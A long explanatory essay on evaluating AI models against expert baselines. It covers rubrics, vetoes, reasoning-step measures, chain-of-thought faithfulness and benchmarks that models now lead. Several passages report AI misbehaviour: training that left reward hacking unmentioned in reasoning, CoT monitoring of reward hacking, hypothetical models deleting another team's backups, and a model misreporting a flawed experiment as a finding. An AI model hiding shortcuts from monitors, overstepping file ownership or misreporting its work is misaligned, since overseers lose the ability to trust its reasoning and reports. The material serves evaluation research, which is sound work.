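A solver can gain points by suggesting many actions. An answer that recommends extending the disk, phoning the owner, restarting the service and checking the logs may satisfy more criteria than an engineer's one-line reply. The evaluator can prevent this by asking for a single next action, or by deducting points for unnecessary or harmful ones. Building the rubric from several experts' answers also distorts the scoring, because each expert's own answer will look incomplete beside the combined one.

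In a **blind rating**, other experts judge each choice and its reasons without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. A good idea can then receive credit even if nobody on the original panel had it. As with coded segments, the answers should all have the same format.

The same raters should also mark the model and the experts on the same cases. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by the Substack author allenlimd, criticises a prominent study of an OpenAI model's clinical reasoning for not doing this. Five of the study's six experiments compared the model with physicians whom different graders had marked on different cases in earlier publications.

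Blind rating needs several raters. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) had experts rate transcripts of simulated counselling sessions. On four of the five scales, one expert's rating had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* ratings, where *r* is the reliability of one:

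$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

For nine experts, this gives 0.69 to 0.76. The paper reports 0.79 to 0.84, which corresponds to about 15 raters, but only eight to ten experts rated each transcript.

Even whole panels can disagree. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second human panel rescored 30 cases, and its kappa with the original panels was 0.41 for diagnosis and 0.32 for safety. A jury of language models reached 0.44 and 0.33. With so few cases rescored, the jury's lead is too small to mean much, but the low agreement between the human panels is a reason not to rely on a single panel.

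**Scoring by outcome** can show that an unpopular choice was better than the popular one, which measuring agreement with a panel can't do. A recording shows only the outcome of the choice the engineer made, but an evaluator with a copy of the server could try all four options several times and see how often each restored the database and what it destroyed. Many professional decisions can't be rerun like this, and a single good outcome may be luck.

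### Vetoes for dangerous choices

Good decisions should not offset a dangerous one in any of these scores. Suppose a model faces 100 decisions like the one in the server case, picks the popular answer 97 times, and deletes another team's backups three times. Its concordance score is 97%, far above the engineers' 70%.

The zero for each deletion doesn't mark it as dangerous either, because a model that suggested compressing some old log files would also get zero if no engineer had thought of it. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* reports that chatbots departed from the expert majority in 68 of 160 answers, but 19 of those 68 raised no safety concern.

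The panel should therefore separately list the choices it considers unacceptable, using harm ratings like those in the decision record, and the evaluator should report how often the model made them. *MedSkillAudit* (2026), a framework for auditing add-ons that help AI agents with medical research, combines scores and vetoes. When its two experts differed by more than one level on whether an add-on was fit for release, the more cautious verdict stood. One expert failed an add-on under all four veto criteria and gave it no score. The other expert's score of 59.6 became the consensus quality score, so a reader who saw only the scores would not have known about the failure.

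Letting any one member of a large panel veto a choice would reject too many safe choices. If each of ten engineers independently objects to 5% of safe choices, at least one will object to 40% of them. Requiring two objections cuts this to 9%, but makes subtle dangers easier to miss. If each engineer has only a 20% chance of recognising a danger, at least one of the ten will spot it 89% of the time, but two or more will do so only 62% of the time. A sensible compromise is that when one engineer objects, the others read the objector's explanation and vote again.

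A model may make critical errors even if experts find none in a sample of its answers. In *Language-dependent variation in observed mechanistic performance of web-enabled large language models*, experts rated 480 answers about immunology twice each and reported no definite critical errors, though they marked 54 of the 960 ratings as uncertain. Even if the raters would have caught every critical error, zero in 480 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or 60 critical errors in 10,000 such decisions.

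## Comparing the steps of reasoning

Two solvers can reach the same decision through very different steps. If coders have labelled the experts' sessions and the model's with the same scheme, an evaluator can measure how similar the sequences of steps are. However, the usual measures treat every step as equally important, so in the server case they would count missing the step that protects another team's data the same as missing any other.

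### Four sessions on the full disk

Suppose coders have labelled these four sessions:

| Session | Steps in order |
|---|---|
| Expert 1 | read, inspect, hypothesise, check, act, verify |
| Expert 2 | read, hypothesise, check, inspect, act, verify |
| Model | read, hypothesise, act, verify |
| Late checker | read, inspect, hypothesise, act, check, verify |

Both experts extend the disk. The model and the late checker delete the backups, and the late checker looks up the owner only afterwards.

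The simplest measure is the **frequency** of each step type. The evaluator works out what share of each session every label takes up, adds the differences between two sessions and halves the total:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are label *i*'s shares in the two sessions. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sessions have no labels in common. Each of the six labels makes up a sixth of Expert 1's session. The model's session has only four of them, each making up a quarter, so the difference is 0.33. The difference between Expert 1 and the late checker is 0 because their sessions have the same shares of each label, and the measure ignores order.

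**Transition probabilities** keep some of the order. The probability of going from label *a* to label *b* is

$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{\text{times } b \text{ follows } a}{\text{times any step follows } a}$$

Both experts follow a hypothesis with a check, while the model and the late checker follow it with an act, and an evaluator would want to find that difference. But transitions cover only neighbouring steps. Expert 2 inspects the system between checking and acting, so a table of what comes immediately before an act would miss the check and make Expert 2 look careless. The tables also need a lot of data, because six labels allow 36 different transitions and ten sessions of six steps contain only 50 transitions.

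**Edit distance** compares whole sequences. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. A computer finds it by working through longer and longer openings of the two sequences:

$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+w_{\text{delete}}\\ D(i,j-1)+w_{\text{insert}}\\ D(i-1,j-1)+w_{\text{replace}}\end{cases}$$

$D(i,j)$ is the smallest total weight of the edits needed to turn the first *i* steps of one sequence into the first *j* steps of the other. Each *w* is the weight of one edit, and keeping a matching step adds nothing to the total.

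If every edit counts as 1, Expert 2 is two edits from Expert 1, because we remove "inspect" and insert it again after "check". The model is two edits from each expert, because we remove both "inspect" and "check". The model is therefore as close to each expert as they are to each other. An evaluator who required only that degree of closeness would pass a model that deleted the files without checking.

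Weights improve this. Suppose that removing or replacing one of Expert 1's checks costs 5 and every other edit still costs 1.

| Compared with Expert 1 | Difference in frequencies | Edits | Weighted edits | Checked before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Model | 0.33 | 2 | 6 | No |
| Late checker | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |

The model now stands out, but the late checker doesn't, because the smallest edit that swaps "check" and "act" moves "act", which avoids the penalty.

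An evaluator therefore needs to check for required steps as well as measure the distance between the AI's steps and the experts'. A rule such as "find out who owns the files before deleting them" is either followed in a session or broken, however similar the other steps are. The rule has to name the action, because the label "act" also covers extending the disk, which doesn't require finding out who owns the files. The rule should be based on what the panel thinks a careful engineer would do, since one based on usual practice would copy the experts' lapses.

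In a **graph**, an edge can mean that one step used another's result, which the order of steps alone doesn't show. Both experts' graphs would then link the check to the act, even though Expert 2 did something else in between. The graph of an engineer who looked up the owner and ignored the answer would not have this link. But a coder has to judge what each step relied on, and for a model, that judgement may depend on whether its reasoning trace is faithful.

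### People and models on the same 30 problems

The largest comparison of this kind is *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, which covers 192,212 reasoning traces and 1,346 think-aloud transcripts. The researchers drew 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science and sorted them into four groups:

- four properties of valid reasoning, such as logical coherence
- five ways of controlling one's own reasoning, such as self-awareness and managing goals
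- seven ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause or by sequence
- twelve operations, such as verification, backtracking and forward chaining, which means reasoning from known facts towards a goal.

The researchers count 18 models, but one is a curated set of 18,000 traces for image problems, some of which began as templates. The direct comparison with people uses only 450 traces, one from each of 15 open-weight text models on each of 30 problems. Ten of the problems have a clear method and answer, ten ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten are open-ended cases.

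GPT-4.1 marked where each element appeared and scored it 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if present. Longer traces contain more elements, so the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

The study shows which differences this kind of analysis can find, but it isn't an expert baseline because the participants weren't experts. An evaluator would have to repeat it with engineers to learn how they differ from models.

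Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 were more common there. Self-awareness and awareness of the situation were more common in people, and the remaining element, spatial organisation, barely appeared in either. The models' higher rates may be partly due to comparing written traces with speech, because people leave familiar steps unsaid.

The wording of the problems may also have affected the result. In one, a close friend takes a day or two to answer "your" messages. A participant said that timely replies mattered to them and that they might have to reconsider the friendship. Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, discussed the situation of "the user" from the outside. Both reached the same diagnosis. The participant was coded as more self-aware, but the model had been asked to describe feelings about a friend it doesn't have.

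**Self-monitoring.** When problems became less structured, people's scores for managing goals and for self-awareness rose slightly, by 0.09 and 0.11, while the models' scores fell by 0.39 and 0.16. The models also verified their steps and evaluated their progress much less on open-ended problems, while people did so about as often as on structured ones. The researchers suggest that models learned to check themselves by training on problems whose answers a computer can verify, and so check less when there is nothing to recompute.

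That explanation is plausible but untested here. If it holds for agents, it would be a concern in the server case, because a model can easily test whether the database works but has no such test for whether the other team would mind.

**Coherence of wrong traces.** In people, logical coherence averaged 1.81 in correct transcripts and 1.02 in incorrect ones. In models, it averaged 1.94 in correct traces and was 0.18 lower in incorrect ones. People also talked more about their own limits when they were going wrong, with remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems." Models instead verified individual steps 71% less in incorrect traces. Muddle and self-doubt are therefore weaker signs of error in models than in people.

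The size of this difference is less certain, because GPT-4.1 may overlook contradictions in fluent prose. The language models in Gull and colleagues' engineering study missed most of the errors planted in otherwise sound solutions. The "incorrect" label is also imprecise, because for problems without a single right answer, GPT-4.1 judged each response against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could have marked a sensible but unusual answer wrong.

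**Order of steps.** The researchers turned each trace into a graph whose edges show whether one element follows another, lies inside it or covers nearly the same text. They then built two paths of up to seven elements for a given type of problem. The typical path starts with the element that most often comes first, then follows the most frequent edge at each step. The successful path follows the edges most strongly associated with correct answers.

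In the large collection of model traces, the typical path began with forward chaining, which came first in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on diagnosis problems. The successful path for both types of problem began with picking out the relevant details. This resembles the way Chi and colleagues' physicists classified a problem by its underlying law, though nobody in the newer study was an expert. On the ten problems with a clear method, however, the successful paths of both people and models began with forward chaining.

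The paths are composites, so a real trace may not follow any of them from start to finish. To test whether the paths mattered, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the successful ones into written instructions and put these before the problems. The five most accurate models improved from 59.0% to 64.3%, with a gain of 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems. The five least accurate lost 3.6 points. The comparison group received no advice, so the improvement may have come from having detailed advice rather than from this particular order of steps.

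### Models that imitate people thinking aloud

An evaluator who can't afford many experts might ask a model to imitate them. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested a similar idea with students in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*. They used 630 remarks that ten students had made while working through chemistry problems in tutoring software. They told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. In one condition it saw only the previous remark, and in the other it also saw the problem, the student's earlier inputs and the software's feedback.

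The imitations were longer than the students' remarks and followed much more smoothly from what came before. In one case, a student said only "Two atoms", and GPT-4.1 continued with an orderly solution to the whole problem. The researchers measured how similar each remark was in meaning to the context before it. GPT-4.1's remarks scored 0.22 higher than the students' when it saw only the previous remark and 0.44 higher when it had the full context, so more information made the imitations less like a student in this respect.

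GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students, who got about 36% of steps right. It predicted an average of 69% with the short context and 83% with the full one. Its predictions barely distinguished the steps that students got right from those they got wrong.

The imitations had little in common with what the students said next, with an average similarity of 0.16 to 0.19. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two students' remarks usually are. The smoothness result is stronger because it compares how a student and a model continued from the same point. Borchers and colleagues found the same pattern with a second, smaller model.

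The study's prompts were simple and included no examples of real students' speech, so better prompting might help. Experts also speak more coherently than novices, which should make them easier to imitate. But an evaluator would still need real recordings to judge the imitation. A model imitating an engineer might produce a full paragraph about data ownership where a real engineer would mutter "not ours". Coders who count checks would then have a baseline drawn from the model's output instead of a real engineer's reasoning.

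### Right answers with invalid traces

All the measures so far compare text with text. If a model's trace doesn't show how it reached its answer, a close match with an expert's steps reveals little about how the model works.

Software can rarely check a trace written in ordinary language. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided this difficulty by using artificial school-maths problems, for which software can identify exactly which quantities each step should use. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (sections of the intestine). The number of organs in a manatee is the glands plus the ilea. A trace that adds the 21 manatees instead of the 21 glands gets the same result with correct arithmetic, but it isn't a valid derivation.

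The researchers trained a small, 124-million-parameter model only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then gave it harder problems.

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On the hardest problems, about half of these invalid traces would pass any check of their format and arithmetic, and the software found the fault only by comparing them with the problem. The model had no incentive to hide anything and had never been given an invalid trace, so unfamiliar difficulty was enough to make it give invalid reasoning with right answers. An evaluator who finds that traces are reliable on routine server tasks can't assume they will be reliable in an unusual emergency.

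Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. In one version, they scrambled the opening of each trace and left the rest intact. The resulting model also wrote scrambled openings, so none of its traces passed the checks. It still solved 83.9% of the 20-operation problems, matching the model trained on clean traces. The intact part of each trace could still contain most of the calculation, so the result shows that a trace can help a model even when part of it is unreadable.

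Another model learned from traces that belonged to unrelated problems, yet it correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range. A model that wrote no trace scored 88%, so this result is poor evidence that such traces help. It does show that a model can write out steps that have nothing to do with its answer.

A trace with few unnecessary steps can also make a model seem to plan more than it does. The original model almost never calculated a quantity it didn't need, but some of this apparent planning was a habit from training, where the questions had always asked for the last quantity in the chain. When the researchers kept the text of 20-operation problems but asked about a different quantity, the share of correct answers that included unnecessary calculations rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In larger problems with more irrelevant statements, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra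 steps led towards the answer to the original question. The effect is modest, since over 90% of the correct answers still had no unnecessary steps.

These models are tiny compared with the ones people use, so the percentages don't apply to those larger models. The study also measures whether traces are valid, not whether they are faithful. A model can write a valid derivation that it didn't use to reach its answer, or do useful work internally and write it up badly.

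### Reasoning written after the answer has settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked inside larger models for signs of when they settled on an answer. They used the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's internal state into probabilities for the next word. After each step of a trace, they measured the probability of the correct answer and checked whether the trace had stated that answer yet. Their measure of agreement is

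$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[(p_t>0.3)=c_t\big]$$

Here *T* is the number of steps, $p_t$ is the probability that the logit lens assigns to the correct answer after step *t*, and $c_t$ records whether the answer has appeared in the text. The bracket equals 1 when both signs are present or both are absent.

Across nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks, the two signs agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement depended heavily on the task, at 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on a test of symbolic logic and 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning test. In 58.0% of the mismatches that the researchers' detectors found, the internal probability had stopped changing while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation.

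Such text might still be useful, as when an engineer settles on a plan and then double-checks it. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they replaced the text of these steps, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, less than when they replaced neighbouring or random steps. When they cut the trace off at one of these steps, accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut it at a random step. The replacement test is more convincing, because a random cut may come earlier, before the model has worked out the answer.

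The measure tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has firmly settled on a wrong answer looks undecided. The study is also limited to fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters.

Coders who count reasoning steps can't see which sentences affected the decision. Three language models that read only the text put 82% of the inspected cases in a different category from the one the internal measurements suggested. A model that had already decided to delete the backups could still write several sentences weighing the alternatives, and a coder might label each one a "check". Experts' records may have a similar problem, since people also give plausible reasons for choices they have already made, so a resemblance between the two records is not enough reason to trust either.

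### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

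If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. An evaluator who coded only the traces would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty was the likely cause, although only two runs were compared. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

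*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several incidents in which Anthropic made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research warns that researchers may miss misbehaviour in the affected models, or mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident. Later models could also inherit the affected models' habits if developers use those models' traces to start their training. Before comparing a model's trace with an expert's transcript, an evaluator should therefore ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised the text of the reasoning.

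### Actions, tool calls and changed inputs

Traces are still useful for finding behavior to investigate. In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, to catch reward hacking in programming tasks. They found that this could work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs. An evaluator should investigate if a model writes that it will delete files it knows belong to someone else. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the model behaved well, especially after training like Google's accidental run.

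**Actions and tool calls** are a firmer basis for comparison. A tool call is a request by the model to run a command, search for something or change a file, and the software that carries it out can log it independently of the trace. An evaluator can apply the sequence measures to these logs and to the experts' command logs. In the server case, "look up the owner, then extend the disk" would then describe actions that were actually taken. Neither log records hypotheses, so that information is lost for both people and models.

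Logs can also mislead about what information a solver used. Some commands that list files show who owns them, so a solver may know the owner without a separate lookup. And a model can look up the owner but ignore the answer, so the log of a lookup shows that the model received the information but not that it affected the model's choice.

Changing the inputs can show that. The evaluator prepares two copies of the server that differ only in who owns the backups. In one, the backups are expired files that belong to the solver's team, and the solver has permission to delete them. In the other, they belong to another team. Suppose three models each attempt both versions 20 times.

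| Model | Deletes its own team's files | Deletes another team's files | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 85 points |
| Y | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0 points |
| Z | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 points |

Ownership clearly affects what Model X does, although its one deletion of another team's files still needs attention. Model Y's choices show no sign of depending on ownership, even though it looks up the owner every time and writes a careful paragraph about the result. With only 20 runs of each version, the difference between Model Y's results on the two versions is uncertain by about 30 points either way, so the evaluator should run more before drawing a firm conclusion. Model Z always extends the disk, which is safe here, but the test can't show whether it would respect ownership if it couldn't extend the disk. The evaluator could test that with a third version of the server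 whose disk can't be extended.

The evaluator should also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the directory's name. If renaming the directory from "old" to "archive" changes how often a model deletes another team's files, the model is relying on the name in a way a careful engineer wouldn't.

An evaluator can run a similar test on the trace. *Cognitive Foundations* suggests changing the result of a verification step and seeing whether the answer changes. An evaluator could stop the model after it writes that another team owns the files, change "another team" to "our team", and let it continue. If the model then deletes the files, that sentence was affecting its decision. If it still doesn't delete them, it may be ignoring the sentence, or it may have gone back to the original command output, so the evaluator should try changing that output as well.

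Experts can take the same test, but only once each, because someone who has seen one version will guess what the other is about. The evaluator can randomly assign engineers to the two versions and compare the groups. With ten engineers in each group, the evaluator could detect only a large difference, but ownership should make a large difference to a careful engineer.

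## Using an expert baseline when models match or beat the experts

On some professional tasks, the best models get better results than the experts who supply the baseline. Matching those experts is then no longer a useful target, but evaluators can still use their results as a unit for measuring how far ahead a model is. Records of how the experts worked can also help evaluators decide which precautions a faster model should keep.

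### A research benchmark that a model leads

In October 2026, P-Zero Research released *TasteVal*, which tests how well people and models design experiments and interpret the results. Its eight machine-learning tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. The researchers recruited 24 experts with experience directly related to their tasks, and at least two experts attempted each task. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reviewing earlier research. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

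To keep programming skill out of the comparison, experts and models only described the experiments they wanted. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote the code, ran it and reported back. Everyone used the same agent, and nobody told it whether it was working for a person or a model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 graphics processor (GPU) and had to finish within 120 hours. Using a separate coding agent doesn't seem to have held models back, because Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it wrote and ran its own code.

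The main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score}}$$

The score used is the lower of the expert's and the model's final scores. If the expert finishes with 70 points after 40 GPU hours and the model reached 70 points after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes below the expert after 40 hours, and the expert passed the model's final score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

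Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The baseline was demanding because it compared the best human attempt on each task with an average of the model's runs. The researchers calculated the interval by resampling tasks and runs, so it probably doesn't account for chance in which experts, of whom there were few, attempted each task.

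Opus 5.5 may not have been ahead on every task. The overall figure is a geometric mean of task multipliers that often differed by orders of magnitude. Multipliers of 20, 4, 1 and 0.35 on four tasks would also average 2.3, although the expert would be well ahead on the last one.

The model was also much cheaper, at $282 for an average run compared with $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's time at $119 an hour. The researchers think models could do much better if they had as much money to spend as the experts. When they made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its total cost rose by 53% and its efficiency by 38%, but the interval for the efficiency gain included zero, so the test was inconclusive.

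Once a model passes the experts' best score, a direct comparison can't show how much further it went, because the multiplier depends only on when it reached that score. The researchers therefore compared the newest models with Opus 5.0 and converted the results into multipliers relative to the experts. For example, if Opus 5.0 were 1.15 times as efficient as the experts, a model twice as efficient as Opus 5.0 would get a multiplier of 2.3.

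The choice of unit also affects how fast progress appears. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. One likely reason is that scores rise slowly late in an attempt. If an expert has 95 points after 20 hours and 100 after 40, a model that improves its final score from 95 to 100 doubles its multiplier from 0.5 to 1, even though it gained only five points.

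These tasks also gave solvers an unusually clear measure of progress, because they could see a score for every experiment. When the researchers hid the scores and the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither fall was statistically significant, and the researchers didn't try this version with Opus 5.5. The experts never worked with hidden scoring and would probably have done worse too, so the lower multipliers understate how the models would compare with experts in the same position.

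### Tasks that software can check and tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, found a similar divide after adding much longer and more open-ended tasks to the time-horizon tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting. Some of the models' abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

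METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The significance of the first result depends on how many human-designed evaluations the same staff would have found useful.

Training may explain part of the divide. If software can check an answer, developers can reward a model automatically for getting it right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check this way. It warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

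Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the first round, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI scored the models' work on the criteria it would apply to an employee's, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI was ready to hand the task over to the model.

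In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with scores of 65%. They may have met the easier criteria, so this doesn't mean they did 65% of the work. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

An evaluator should look at how a model reached its findings, as one failure by GPT-6 Astra shows. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set the output limit too low for them to finish answering, and 22% of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who had looked at a few of the empty answers would probably have found the fault in the experiment.

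Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six newer models still fell short of the employee standard in November, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

These results probably understate how much of Epoch AI's work models can do. Before publishing the first round, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If an evaluator keeps removing the tasks that models can do, models will always fail the ones that remain. The evaluator should also report how many tasks it has removed and why.

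### Benchmarks that experts no longer win

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) argues that the old recipe for reasoning benchmarks is obsolete. That recipe called for easily graded, text-only tasks that experts could finish in several hours and on which they outperformed models. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, followed it and stayed useful for unusually long, but models now score too high for it to distinguish them. The article recommends dropping at least one of these requirements.

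Each option gives experts a different role:

| What the benchmark gives up | Example | What experts contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Matching furniture parts to pictures in the assembly instructions | A score to beat |
| Short tasks | A long series of strategy games, in which players learn from earlier ones | A score to beat, at greater expense |
| Easy grading | A competition for research papers or short stories | Judgement of the work |
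| Experts doing better than models | Unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions software can check | The record of what people have failed to solve |

The first two options may only work temporarily. In May, the best models scored about 40% on the furniture task, which Epoch AI's staff could do in well under half an hour, but there is no obvious reason for that gap to last. The last option works for longer. *TasteVal* uses a version of it, with tasks on which the best achievable score is far above the experts'.

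A benchmark with no upper limit can keep measuring ability long after models pass the experts. But it doesn't show whether a model would take care with another team's files, so it can't replace a record of the way careful people work.

### Should a model still reason like an expert?

The case for resemblance is that people can check and predict familiar reasoning more easily. An engineer who reviews Solver B's session knows what to expect at each stage and would notice a missing ownership lookup. The engineer could also guess what Solver B would do if the disk couldn't be extended. Both would be harder with a model that worked in an unfamiliar way.

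The argument against scoring models by their resemblance to experts is that it penalises better methods and rewards experts' mistakes. Suppose Solver C finds the backups at 02:14 and extends the disk at once, without looking up who owns them. The database recovers at 02:22, eight minutes earlier than it did for Solver B. Solver C then looks up the owner and warns them that their backups nearly filled the disk.

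Solver C's method is better. Extending the disk is safe whoever owns the backups, so Solver C could put off looking up the owner while the database was losing customers' records. But Solver C's coded steps up to the recovery are read, inspect, act and verify. This sequence is one edit away from that of Solver A, who deleted the files, and two edits away from Solver B's. An evaluator who rewarded resemblance would mark Solver C down, even though that session was the best of the three.

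Experts can also share a mistake. For example, all ten recorded engineers might restore the database, write a test record and stop without finding out why the disk filled up, so it fills again the following night. If models are scored on agreement with the panel, a model that did the same would get full marks, and one that looked for the cause would lose marks for differing from the experts.

Ease of checking is a weak reason to want resemblance here, because Solver C's session is easy to check despite its unusual order. The reviewer only has to know that Solver C had permission to extend the disk and deleted nothing. Prediction is a better reason, but if the disk could be extended in every recorded case, a close match with the engineers wouldn't show what the model would do on a server where the disk couldn't be extended.

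Evaluators can measure both benefits directly. They can plant faults in logs from experts and models, then measure how many faults reviewers find and how long it takes. They can also ask engineers to predict what each solver will do on an altered server. If the engineers predict a model's actions no better than someone who assumes it will act like the average engineer, they don't understand that model well. If a model's faults are easy to find and its choices are easy to predict, evaluators don't need to give it extra credit for sounding like an engineer.

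*TasteVal* gives an example of an expert habit that may be worth requiring. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs. They later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

Repeating runs makes a solver less likely to mistake random variation for improvement. Suppose scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a solver tests a change that has no effect. If the solver runs each version once, the change has a 24% chance of looking at least a point better. With four runs of each version, the chance falls to 8%. This takes four times as much computing, so it isn't worth doing before every minor decision.

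Yet Fable 5.1 seems to have done about as well as the best experts without this habit. Its multiplier was 1.68 on the seven tasks it agreed to attempt, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81. Scoring on these tasks was fast and had little random variation, which may have made repetition less valuable. The habit could matter much more in research where results are noisy and nobody supplies a reliable score.

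Other differences are harder to judge. Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea partway through, while people typically made one change at a time. Changing one thing at a time makes results easier to interpret but can slow the search. The results don't separate the effect of this habit from everything else the model did differently.

The models that beat the experts did so with methods that experts would recognise. A language model labelled 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. It also found none in the experts' submissions, most of which combined existing methods. At least on these tasks, there is little support so far for the fear that judging models by their resemblance to experts would suppress radically new methods.

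An evaluator should ask what each expert step prevents, rather than score overall resemblance. The ownership lookup prevents harm to other people's files, so a solver needs it before deleting anything but can postpone it when extending the disk. Repeated runs help avoid mistaking luck for progress, so a solver needs them when the difference is small and the decision matters.

### Experts working with AI

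Experts willing to work without AI are becoming harder to recruit. In August 2025, METR began a second trial of AI's effect on software developers, with more participants than the 16 in its first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

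In the same post, METR (2026) warns that it was probably missing the most active AI users. Their absence would make AI's benefit look smaller than it is. It would also distort an unaided expert baseline, because people who still agree to work without AI may differ in skill or experience from those who refuse.

Timing is also harder because some developers now run several AI agents at once. If an engineer supervises three agents on three tasks for an hour, the evaluator could record an hour or 20 minutes for each task, but neither figure is quite comparable to times recorded when engineers worked on one task at a time.

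Evaluators can instead give every expert an AI assistant and vary which one they get. METR's script-optimisation pilot did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. Its result is the same kind of ratio as *TasteVal*'s compute multiplier, with hours of human work in place of GPU hours:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{8 \text{ hours with Opus 4.6}}{4.4 \text{ hours with Fable 5}} \approx 1.8$$

This design avoids asking anyone to work without AI, and random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was much better than the other. But the pilot covered only one task, and METR published it as an unpolished note with less review than its research posts.

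The ratio measures how much more a newer model helps than an older one. The evaluator also needs a group in which the model works alone, to find out whether the expert adds anything. The expert might add little, as in the medical study by Wu and colleagues, where physicians who could use AI scored lower than many AI systems working alone. A baseline of experts with AI may therefore be easier for a model to beat than the model's own score without an expert.

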